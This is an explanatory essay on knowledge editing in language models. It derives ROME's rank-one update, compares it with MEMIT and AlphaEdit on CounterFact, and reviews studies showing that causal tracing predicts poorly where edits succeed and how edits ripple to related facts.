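To change a fact, Meng and colleagues treat the second weight matrix of one MLP layer, *W*, as a memory. In their version, a key is not one neuron's pattern but the whole vector *k* of activations inside the MLP, and *W k* is the value that the layer returns for it. Editing the Eiffel Tower's location means finding a new matrix *W*′ that returns a new value *v*∗ for the tower's key *k*∗:

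*W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗.

Many matrices do this, but most would ruin the layer's response to everything else. Let the columns of *K* be the existing keys and the columns of *V* their values. The researchers assume that *W* already minimizes the squared error ‖*W K* − *V*‖². Of the matrices that satisfy the new condition, they want the *W*′ with the smallest error ‖*W*′*K* − *V*‖².

A best fit without the condition satisfies *W K K*ᵀ = *V K*ᵀ. With the condition, the standard method of Lagrange multipliers adds one term, which contains an unknown vector *Λ*:

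*W*′*K K*ᵀ = *V K*ᵀ + *Λ k*∗ᵀ.

Write *C* for *K K*ᵀ and subtract the equation for *W* from the one for *W*′. The values *V* cancel, leaving

(*W*′ − *W*) *C* = *Λ k*∗ᵀ, and so *W*′ = *W* + *Λ* (*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ.

Putting this into the condition *W*′*k*∗ = *v*∗ gives *Λ*, and the complete edit is

*W*′ = *W* + (*v*∗ − *W k*∗)(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

The added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one, hence the method's name.

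To get *k*∗, the researchers feed the model short random texts that end in "Eiffel Tower", record the activations inside the MLP at "Tower", and average them. In GPT-2 XL this vector has 6,400 entries. The random openings make the key less dependent on context, and leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score on the researchers' benchmark from 89.2 to 86.1.

No existing part of the model contains *v*∗, so they search for it with an optimization program. The program replaces the layer's output at "Tower" with a vector and adjusts that vector, in at most 20 steps, until the model gives "Rome" a high probability. It also penalizes changes in how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The model's weights don't change during this search.

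Nobody can list all the keys a layer has learned to respond to, so the researchers estimate *C* from a sample. They run Wikipedia articles through the model and collect 100,000 activation vectors from both ordinary words and names. Only the relative sizes of the entries in *C* matter, because multiplying *C* by a constant does not change the formula's result. Once *C* is computed, an edit takes about two seconds.

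### A worked example with two keys

A two-dimensional example shows the role of *C* most easily. Let *k*₁ = (1, 0) be the key for the Eiffel Tower and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8) the key for the Louvre, which the edit should leave in Paris. Let the output (1, 0) stand for Paris and (0, 1) for Rome. Before the edit, both keys produce (1, 0). To place the tower in Rome, the edit has to change its output by (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

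According to the formula, the output for any other key *k* moves by a fraction of the same change:

(*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k* / ((*C*⁻¹*k*₁)ᵀ*k*₁).

Suppose first that we ignore the other keys and set *C* to the identity matrix. Then *C*⁻¹*k*₁ is (1, 0), and the fraction for the Louvre is 0.6, because its key overlaps with the tower's by that much. The Louvre's output becomes (1, 0) + 0.6 × (−1, 1) = (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to Rome than to Paris.

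Now compute *C* from the two stored keys:

*C* = *k*₁*k*₁ᵀ + *k*₂*k*₂ᵀ, with the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

This gives *C*⁻¹*k*₁ = (1, −0.75). The denominator is still 1, and the numerator for the Louvre is 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so the edit moves the tower to Rome without changing the Louvre's output. This works because (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to *k*₂ but not to *k*₁.

Adding a third key, *k*₃ = (0, 1) for Notre-Dame, breaks this protection. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both *k*₂ and *k*₃, so no edit of this kind can move the tower without disturbing at least one of the others. With all three keys in *C*, the formula gives *C*⁻¹*k*₁ = (0.82, −0.24). The Louvre's output now moves by 0.37 times the change to the tower's output, and Notre-Dame's moves by 0.29 times that change in the opposite direction. For this change to the tower, these shifts have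 the smallest possible sum of squares.

GPT-2 XL is in the same position on a larger scale. Its keys have 6,400 dimensions, and the sample alone contains 100,000 keys. Once the keys to be protected point in every direction, *C* can only spread the damage. It strongly protects directions used heavily in the Wikipedia sample and gives rare ones little protection.

### How to score an edit

After the MLP edit, GPT-2 XL completed the original sentence with Rome. When asked what the tower is, it answered "the symbol of Rome", and it also placed the tower opposite St. Peter's Basilica. For comparison, the researchers trained the model to give the same new answer by changing the attention weights of a late layer, where tracing had found a strong effect. This model also said that the tower is in Rome, but it called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it is. Only the MLP edit also changed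 the answers to related questions.

To measure this on a large scale, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to write into a model. An older test had checked for damage by asking about a random unrelated fact, and methods that wrecked neighbouring facts passed it as easily as careful ones. CounterFact checks the neighbours. For an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, its scores mean the following:

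- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model finds "Rome" more probable than "Paris" on the original prompt.
- The paraphrase score is the same share for prompts that put the question differently.
- The neighbourhood score, which measures specificity, is the share of prompts about other places in Paris, such as the Louvre, for which "Paris" is still more probable than "Rome".

The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three, which stays low if any one of them is low. The table shows results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each applied to a fresh copy. Ordinary fine-tuning trains one layer further on the new fact, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how much each weight can change. MEND trains a second network to predict the right weight changes.

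| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

The unedited model already preferred the false answer in 22.2 percent of cases and got 78.1 percent of the neighbours right. ROME lowered accuracy on the neighbours by 2.7 percentage points. Fine-tuning without the constraint spread the new answer to the neighbours, while fine-tuning with it failed on half of the paraphrases. Editing knowledge neurons had almost no effect.

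These scores are lenient because they compare only two answers. An edit counts as a success if the model gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris", even if it would output a third city. With ROME, the new answer usually led clearly on the original prompts, by an average of 97.9 percentage points, compared with 62.7 on paraphrases. The researchers also note that edits work in one direction only. Editing a fact about the Space Needle does not change the model's answer to a question about Seattle's landmarks, because that question has a different key.

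### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time, and its results deteriorate when it is applied repeatedly to the same model. In tests on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, this began at 32 edits. The same group therefore developed MEMIT. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) presents the method and illustrates it with an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport to baseball.

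MEMIT writes many facts at once. Let *K*₁ contain the new keys and *R* the change that each of them needs. The matrix added to *W* is

*Δ* = *R K*₁ᵀ (*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹,

where *C*₀ is *C* multiplied by a constant that sets how much the old keys count. ROME insists on the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT accepts a small error in the new facts to spare the old ones. For a single new key in a single layer, *Δ* is ROME's update multiplied by *s*/(1 + *s*), with *s* = *k*∗ᵀ*C*₀⁻¹*k*∗. The more the old keys count, the smaller *s* becomes and the weaker the edit.

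MEMIT also divides each change among several layers. In GPT-J, it edits the MLPs in layers 3 to 8, which tracing identified. It first computes what the hidden state after layer 8 should be, then updates the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and so on up to layer 8.

After 10,000 CounterFact edits to one copy of GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours (the unedited model scored 83.5). ROME scored about 50 on all three, no better than choosing between the two answers at random.

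*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the perpendicular vector in the two-key example. ROME and MEMIT take old keys into account, but AlphaEdit allows only changes that leave the protected keys' outputs unchanged. It finds the directions perpendicular to all the protected keys, known as the null space, and projects each update onto those directions before adding it to the weights.

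An edit perpendicular to every sampled key would preserve the protected knowledge exactly, but with 100,000 keys and only several thousand dimensions, hardly any such directions exist. Fang and colleagues therefore also use directions in which the keys have very small components, those with eigenvalues below 0.01 in the matrix. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only the sampled keys.

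After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 for efficacy, against 65.7 for MEMIT, and 94.2 for paraphrases, against 64.7. Its neighbourhood score of 67.9 was better than MEMIT's 51.6 but well below the unedited model's 89.5. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports nearly the same scores. In its longer tests, performance held steady up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and the method's advantage did not carry over evenly to newer models.

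The choice of sample also matters. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to the model Qwen3-8B. The edited model solved 79.9 percent of a set of school mathematics problems when *C* came from text the model had generated itself, but 10.9 percent when *C* came from Wikipedia. Encyclopedia articles contain little arithmetic, so the Wikipedia sample had left the directions the model needs for arithmetic unprotected from the edits.

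### Tracing in 2026, and the inference from editing to storage

Researchers still begin with tracing, though it often guides their choice of layer less directly than in 2022. According to *EngramEdit* (2026), tracing now "identifies, or motivates a fixed choice of" the layer to edit. In the second case, an engineer chooses one layer for each model and uses it for every fact.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the procedure to models that start with blanks for the whole answer and fill them in over several steps, rather than writing from left to right. Each token in these models can attend to tokens both before and after it, so tracing could have located a fact anywhere in the sentence. Yet in the two models tested, LLaDA and Dream, it again pointed to MLPs in the early to middle layers at the last token of the subject, although the peaks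 were weaker and broader than in comparable left-to-right models.

Edits at that token worked for single-token answers but were much less reliable for longer ones, such as "Inter Miami" as Lionel Messi's club. Park and Jo had optimized *v*∗ for a sentence in which the whole answer was blank, but during generation the model also processes sentences in which part of the answer is already filled in. Including these partly filled sentences in the optimization largely solved the problem, so the failure came from how they had computed the new value, not from where they had made the edit.

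Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, traced spoken questions through Qwen2-Audio, which combines a speech encoder with a language model. They added noise to the part of the audio containing the subject's name. Restoring clean states helped both in the later layers of the speech encoder and in the language model. Editing one layer in each part gave an overall score of 77.6, compared with 71.4 for editing the speech encoder alone and 64.1 for the language model alone. The researchers treat the layers with the largest effects as "primary storage sites" for a fact.

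That phrase goes further than the measurement, which shows only that restoring a state there helps bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues inferred that the fact is stored there because editing it there works. They had tried ROME at many combinations of token and layer in GPT-2 XL, and it worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where the tracing effect had also peaked. They took this as evidence of an understanding "not only of where factual associations are stored, but also how".

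The inference assumes that an edit succeeds only where the old fact was stored. It is a natural inference, because tracing and editing are different interventions and they agreed, but the derivation doesn't require that assumption. Simply minimizing the disturbance to the layer's existing outputs, ‖(*W*′ − *W*)*K*‖², gives the same formula whether or not *W* ever held anything about the Eiffel Tower. The agreement was also between averages over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the experiment that established the mismatch between tracing and editing, found tracing effects "very weakly predictive" of edit success.

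## Testing whether tracing shows where to edit

If a model stores a fact in one layer, editing that layer should work better than editing another. Averages over many facts cannot test this. Suppose tracing peaks at layer 3 for half of the facts and at layer 9 for the other half, while every fact is easiest to edit at layer 6. The average peak is also layer 6, so tracing and editing seem to agree, even though tracing gives the wrong layer for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, by Peter Hase and three colleagues, therefore compares tracing and editing one fact at a time.

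### One fact at a time

The experiments used GPT-J, which has 28 layers, and about a tenth of the CounterFact prompts. GPT-J completed 32.6 percent of these prompts correctly, which left 652 stored facts to look for by tracing.

For each fact, the researchers restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. They defined the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that this recovered, calculated by dividing the indirect effect by the total effect.

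They then used ROME to write a false answer into the model, trying nine different layers for each fact: 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28. Layer 6 is ROME's usual choice in GPT-J. They measured success with a rewrite score:

rewrite score = [*P*(false, after) − *P*(false, before)] / [1 − *P*(false, before)].

An edit that raises the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.9 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.9.

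Facts with a larger tracing effect at layer 6 had slightly lower rewrite scores there, with a correlation of −0.13. If tracing showed where to edit, their scores should have been higher. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer except the last. Many of the facts had their tracing peak in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but ROME could still change them at layer 6.

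The researchers also fitted regressions to see how much of the variance in the rewrite scores each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6 percent. Together they explained 94.8 percent, so tracing added 0.1 percentage points to what the layer explained.

The 94.7 percent mostly reflects the failure at layer 28, which makes it less impressive than it looks. ROME changes what an MLP layer outputs at the subject's last token. This change can affect the answer only if attention in a later layer carries it to the end of the prompt, and layer 28 is the last layer. The spread of the scores fits this explanation. If one layer in nine always scored 0 and the other eight always scored 1, the standard deviation would be √(1/9 × 8/9), or 0.314. The regression on tracing alone explained almost nothing, so its typical error of 0.315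 is close to the standard deviation of the actual scores.

ROME's high scores at the other layers also left little variation for tracing to explain, so the weak correlation alone proves less than it seems to. Scores with more room to vary are better evidence. Layer alone explained 27.9 percent of the variance in the score on paraphrased prompts, and layer plus tracing explained 30.3 percent. For the average of the rewrite, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, the figures were 62.0 and 62.9 percent. At most layers, facts with larger tracing effects had somewhat lower average scores, so following the trace would, if anything, have made the edits slightly worse.

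Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison with GPT-2 XL, with a second set of facts, and with a method that sets MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them, as tracing does. They also tested the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, because a fact spread over the whole network would be partly present wherever one edits. Even for these facts, tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 percent.

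### Five versions of the editing task

Writing a false fact into a model may not require knowing where the model stores the true one, so the researchers tried four other tasks, some closer to what tracing measures. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", and the true answer is Spain. The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the regressions explained, for ROME and for constrained fine-tuning of five neighbouring layers.

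| Task | Goal of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make "Sweden" probable | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" improbable | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
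| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more probable | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" probable although noise hides the subject | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

They also ran MEMIT and single-layer fine-tuning. Across the twenty combinations of task and method, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

The result for erasure is the most surprising one. Someone who wants to suppress an answer would seem to need its location more than someone who wants to write a new one, but tracing helped no more with erasing than with injecting. (Erasure here only means lowering the probability of the answer on a given prompt, which is a much weaker result than removing the fact.)

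Tracing helped most with fact forcing by fine-tuning. This task uses the same noisy input as tracing, and the edit trains a layer to do what restoring a clean state does. A layer where restoring works is therefore a somewhat better place to train. Aiming at the true answer doesn't explain the result, because amplification does that too and tracing did not help there as much. But fact forcing has no practical use, because people don't add this kind of noise to their inputs.

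Even in this case, the best policy was to ignore the trace and always edit an early or middle layer. This is probably because a layer's position determines how many later layers can process the new vector and carry it to the end of the prompt, whichever fact is edited. Tracing could only add information about how facts differ at a given layer, and those differences mattered little.

### Why the best place to edit can lie elsewhere

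Each layer adds its output to the hidden state. Let *h*₀ be a token's starting vector, and let *a*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ be what attention and the MLP add in layer *i*. After layer *L* the hidden state is

*h* = *h*₀ + (*a*₁ + *m*₁) + … + (*a*_L + *m*_L).

Later layers receive only this sum, with no record of which layer contributed what. Suppose that at the token "Tower", the MLPs in layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 4 and 1 units towards Paris. Restoring layer 6 has the largest effect, so tracing identifies that layer. But an engineer can edit layer 5 so that it adds 10 units towards Rome instead of 1 towards Paris. Layers 6 and 7 still add 5 units towards Paris, but the 10 towards Rome outweigh them, and the model answers "Rome".

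In a real model, the changed sum also affects what later layers compute, so the contributions don't simply add up. ROME's search for the new value accounts for this because it optimizes the model's final answer. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this leaves a puzzle, because a transformer's layers are not interchangeable, and swapping them badly damages a model.

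A further reason is that recall takes several steps. In the usual account, as in the Michael Jordan example, the model combines the tokens of the name, MLP layers look up the sport along with other associations, and other parts then extract the sport at the last token. This account comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), also led by Mor Geva, and from a study of how the model Pythia 2.8B recalls athletes' sports. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it.

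A clean state from any of these steps can bring the answer back. A state from before the lookup contains the name, which later layers can still use to find the sport, while a state from after the lookup already contains the sport. The tracing effect, which is the change in the probability of "basketball", can be equally large in both cases. A high value therefore shows that information needed for the answer passes through that point, but not whether the layer there supplies the fact.

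The steps may also use different parts in different models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking the early MLP layers greatly reduced factual recall in most GPT-type models and in Llama 3.1 8B. In most Qwen models and in Llama 3.2 3B, blocking early attention layers had this effect. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen depended on both. The idea that models keep facts in their MLPs comes largely from experiments on GPT-type models and may not hold for others.

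### From a successful edit back to a location

Meng and colleagues had reasoned in the opposite direction, from ROME's success to where knowledge is stored. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on a general trait, truthfulness, in the model Alpaca-7B. Each of its 32 attention layers has 32 heads, units that work in parallel, for a total of 1,024.

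An earlier method selected the 16 heads whose activity best let a simple classifier tell true answers from false ones. It then added a vector to each head's output, pointing from the average for false answers towards the average for true ones. This made the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with 16 random heads, the result was much worse, often with no noticeable change. This looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

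They then changed only how they computed the edit. They trained it on pairs of true and false answers to find the best possible change within the 16 selected heads, and this worked about as well as training all the heads. But the best possible change at the random heads was often just as good, even though the simpler method had failed at those same heads. It had failed there because it computed its vectors from the same activity the classifier used, and where that activity contains little information about truth, the vectors are mostly noise.

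Sixteen heads might give an editor enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 single heads, again chosen at random. For five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as training all the heads, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five. Editing one head in 1,024 is about as local as an edit can be, but if several heads work equally well, none of them is the single location of the behaviour.

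Truthfulness is a broad tendency, so it may be easier than a specific fact to influence from many places. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. But ROME could edit specific facts from many places too, since it worked at eight of the nine layers that Hase and colleagues tried in GPT-J.

### A layer that had no part in the answer

Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that an edit can succeed in the wrong place. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses linear algebra to show how. The argument is easiest to follow with an MLP layer that has only two neurons.

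Suppose the layer's activations are (1, 0) for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (−1, 0) for "The Colosseum is in". The first number distinguishes the two landmarks, but the weights that follow multiply it by zero, so it never affects the output. The second number is 0 for both landmarks. If it fell to −1, which doesn't normally happen, the weights would make "Rome" more likely. The layer therefore contributes nothing to either answer, and replacing the tower's activations with the Colosseum's doesn't change the output.

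Now a researcher replaces only the part of the tower's activations that lies along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 with the same part of the Colosseum's. This part measures 1/√2 for the tower and −1/√2 for the Colosseum, so the replacement adds −√2 *v*, which is (−1, −1). The tower's activations become (0, −1), and the model answers "Rome". The answer changes because *v* combines the two numbers. The first differs between the landmarks but has no effect on the answer. Replacing the part along *v* carries that difference into the second number, which does affect the answer but is otherwise the same for both landmarks. Makelov and colleagues call the second number a dormant pathway, which the intervention has activated. The result wrongly suggests that *v* stores where landmarks are.

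They found directions like this in GPT-2 XL. Replacing the activations along a single direction changed the model's answer about a landmark or another subject, while replacing all of the layer's activations had almost no effect. The change also disappeared when they left out the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output of the following weights.

The result applies to ROME because a rank-one edit also acts along a single direction. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits with a single-direction intervention, whose rewrite scores fell below 0.001 without the ignored part. Most of these layers lie above the peak in MLP tracing effects, around layer 17. ROME can therefore succeed in a layer by opening a new path through it, even if the layer played no role in recalling the fact. ROME is supposed to change the model, so this is not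 a fault, but its success doesn't show that the fact was there before. In a separate task, where the model had to work out which of two people a sentence would mention next, the researchers found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, which cannot contain anything the model learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, and that the examples result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their interventions. Makelov and colleagues concede that a layer that contributes nothing overall could contain two real signals that cancel each other out, and that an intervention along one direction would then separate them. They consider this unlikely to happen in layer after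 layer. The objection weakens the claim that such directions are always spurious. But a successful edit doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, so anyone who wants to infer storage from an edit needs other evidence to rule one out.

### Neurons for "these" and "those"

Successful edits were also part of the evidence for knowledge neurons, the handful of MLP neurons per fact that Dai and colleagues had found in BERT. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar. They gave BERT sentences such as "Carl cures ____ horses", where the missing word should be "those" rather than "that".

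The search narrowed grammatical number down to two neurons. It identified one of them for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and the other for 93 percent of the pairs with "this" and 75 percent of the pairs with "that". By the usual measures, grammar was as localized as facts, and the neurons for both were in the top layers.

Switching off the plural neuron made plural words less probable. It also made "scattered" less probable, although the word is also grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". "Scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns, so the neuron seems to reflect which words tend to appear together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off such neurons changed BERT's choice between the right and the wrong word in at most 5.2 percent of cases.

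Niu and colleagues also found that ROME's edits depend on the exact wording. After an edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain". When they edited a country's capital, the change carried over to the reverse statement, that the new city is the capital of that country, in only about a quarter of cases.

They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their experiments show only that the search finds a few influential neurons for very different kinds of regularity, and that these neurons can influence an answer's probability without determining which answer the model gives. Finding neurons for grammar doesn't show that there are none for facts, since a model has to learn grammar too and may well store what it learns in its weights. Whether a pattern that fails on "tooth pain" counts as knowledge depends on how one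 defines knowledge.

Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about tracing but reject the suggestion that understanding a model better may not help to change it. They argue that researchers have looked at too small a part of the model, and that a fuller account of how attention and MLPs work together would lead to better edits.

### Locating the lookup

The best evidence for that view comes from Guo and colleagues. They distinguish methods such as tracing, which locate whatever affects the output, from methods that look for a particular step of recall. They hypothesized that edits should target the step that looks up the fact. If an edit changes only how the model extracts Michael Jordan's sport from the hidden state, "basketball" is still there, and the model may extract it another way when the question has a different format.

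To find where the model looks up an athlete's sport, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the hidden states at each layer. They selected the MLPs in the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply, because the model was evidently adding the sport there. This method works only if there are few possible answers, and here there were three: basketball, baseball and football. For CounterFact, they worked backwards from the output, first identifying the parts that write the answer directly and then the MLPs that contribute most through those parts.

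They compared localization methods by fine-tuning only the parts each method selected in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, keeping the number of weights the same across methods. Some edits changed the sports of 16 or 64 athletes, while others changed every basketball player's sport to golf. The tests were harder than answering a paraphrased question. In one, the model had to choose the sport from four options. In another, the researchers retrained the edited model on the true answers for half of the edited facts and checked whether it also recovered the true answers for the other half.

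Edits to the lookup layers were the most robust, and the old answers came back more slowly or not at all. Classifiers also detected more of the new answer and less of the old in the hidden states. Editing the parts that tracing and similar methods selected was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse.

This is compatible with what Hase and colleagues found. Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for all athletes and another for CounterFact facts, so they did not predict which layer suits an individual fact. Hase and colleagues found that some layers are better for nearly all facts, and that a fact's own trace adds almost nothing. The two studies also measured different things. An edit gets a high rewrite score if it reliably produces "golf" on the original prompt, even if the model still picks basketball from a list. Knowing how recall works did help on the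 harder tests, but getting that knowledge took manual analysis of each model and each kind of fact, which would be hard to repeat for every fact someone might want to correct.

### Newer evidence on wording and method

A fact about the Eiffel Tower should have the same location however one asks about it. The three sentences for which Benz and colleagues got different layers in GPT-2 XL show how little the wording has to change:

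| Prompt | Layer with the largest effect |
|---|---|
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle in Seattle, the layer identified by tracing moved from 18 to 14 when the prompt changed from "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". These few prompts were hand-picked, and the results stayed within the same broad region of a 48-layer model. But an engineer who uses ROME has to pick one layer, and the trace for one sentence may not show which layer to pick for another.

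The researchers also followed an edited fact through the layers. Before the edit, GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa", and a word connected with that country first appeared among its ten leading candidates at layer 39. After they used ROME at layer 17 to change the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the leading candidate at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the old fact where it was stored, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. The new answer seems instead to reach the output by a more direct route, as one would expect from a vector optimized to produce a single word. Tracing had pointed to layer 7 for this fact, and an edit there gave similar results.

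Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers*, studied where to put new knowledge without using tracing. They trained small additional matrices in the early, middle or late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and left the original weights unchanged. The late layers worked best of the three for new facts, and the early layers did poorly. But the early layers did well for new words with familiar meanings. With matrices in those layers, the model learned 97.2 percent of the test items, compared with 99.7 percent when every layer had them. It was less good at using the words in new contexts.

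ROME and MEMIT usually write facts earlier than the late layers. The difference is probably due to which tokens each method acts on. ROME makes its change at the subject's last token, whereas the additional matrices act on every token, including the last one of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The best layer for a new fact therefore depends on how one writes it, and one cannot find that layer from a map of the old facts alone. Training matrices in all layers worked better still, and the model answered 89.6 percent of the test items on new facts correctly.

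### What a useful location would have to predict

A localization method is useful to an engineer if it improves on a simple rule such as "always edit layer 6". To test this, a researcher would use the method to pick a layer for each fact before editing it, then check whether edits at that layer work better than edits at the usual layer and at randomly chosen layers. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that the comparison is fair only if the researcher optimizes the edits equally well at every layer. Tracing fails this test in the models that Hase and colleagues examined, the larger of which had 6 billion parameters. They tested only short English prompts and caution that larger models may behave differently.

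If the location is supposed to belong to the fact rather than the sentence, it should also stay the same when the question is reworded. The score for an edit has to reflect what the engineer wants. If it counts only answers to the original prompt, nearly every layer scores about equally well, which leaves no differences to predict. A good location can make more difference to the score on Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice and retraining tests.

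To remove a fact, an engineer has to know every place from which the model could still supply the old answer. These places can include the second set of layers that Hochman and colleagues found deeper in the network. Changing an answer requires only one place where a new signal can outweigh the old one, and most layers seem to provide that. A method that finds the best layer for changing someone's phone number could therefore miss other layers that still produce the old number.

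## What else changes when one fact is edited

A person who came to believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome would change other beliefs too. She would place the tower in Italy, near the Tiber, and infer that its ticket sellers probably speak Italian. CounterFact, the test on which ROME scored well, has no questions about these related beliefs.

*But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested a few more prompts, mostly on GPT-2. When asked how to get to the Eiffel Tower, the edited model gave directions past the Colosseum. But it completed "The famous tower in Rome is called the" with "Colosseum", and "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". In one case it then added that the tower is in Rome.

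Whether an edit takes effect seems to depend on the name used for the subject. ROME attaches the new answer to a key computed from the subject's last token, so the edit has little effect unless the prompt produces a similar key. After an edit that made French the mother tongue of Jeff Bezos, the model gave that answer whenever the prompt contained his name, and even described a childhood in Paris. When the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon", the model answered Spanish. Things that should not change can also have similar keys. An edit about where cheese comes from altered the answers for some kinds of cheese, but not for "fromage". *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes unwanted side effects mainly to closeness between the model's internal vectors, which need not match what people consider related.

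### A new brother for Prince

The post used a handful of prompts. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) ran a systematic test in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built RippleEdits, a set of 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 test questions each. Half of the edits add recent facts, and the others are false statements about random or popular subjects. The researchers counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit.

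One edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of the six kinds of question and the percentage of each that GPT-2 XL answered correctly across all edits.

| What the model should say after the edit | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prince is a sibling of Carminowe | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Carminowe's profession is among those of Prince's siblings | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
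| Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Prince's mother is the same as before | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row is the most worrying because the model had answered these questions correctly before the ROME edit, and got more than 60 percent of them wrong afterward, though the edit should not have changed the answers. CounterFact misses this damage because it checks the same property of other subjects, such as the location of the Louvre, and not other properties of the edited subject. The models did much better when a question only used another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, with at least 86.8 percent correct in every setting.

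When an edit failed to carry over, the model usually did not give the old answer either. In a sample of 200 failures with ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5 percent of cases, said something like "unknown" in 45 percent, and produced a wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5 percent.

The researchers also tried leaving the weights unchanged and starting the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact. On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average. The model could therefore draw many consequences from a fact stated in the prompt that it could not draw when the fact was edited into its weights.

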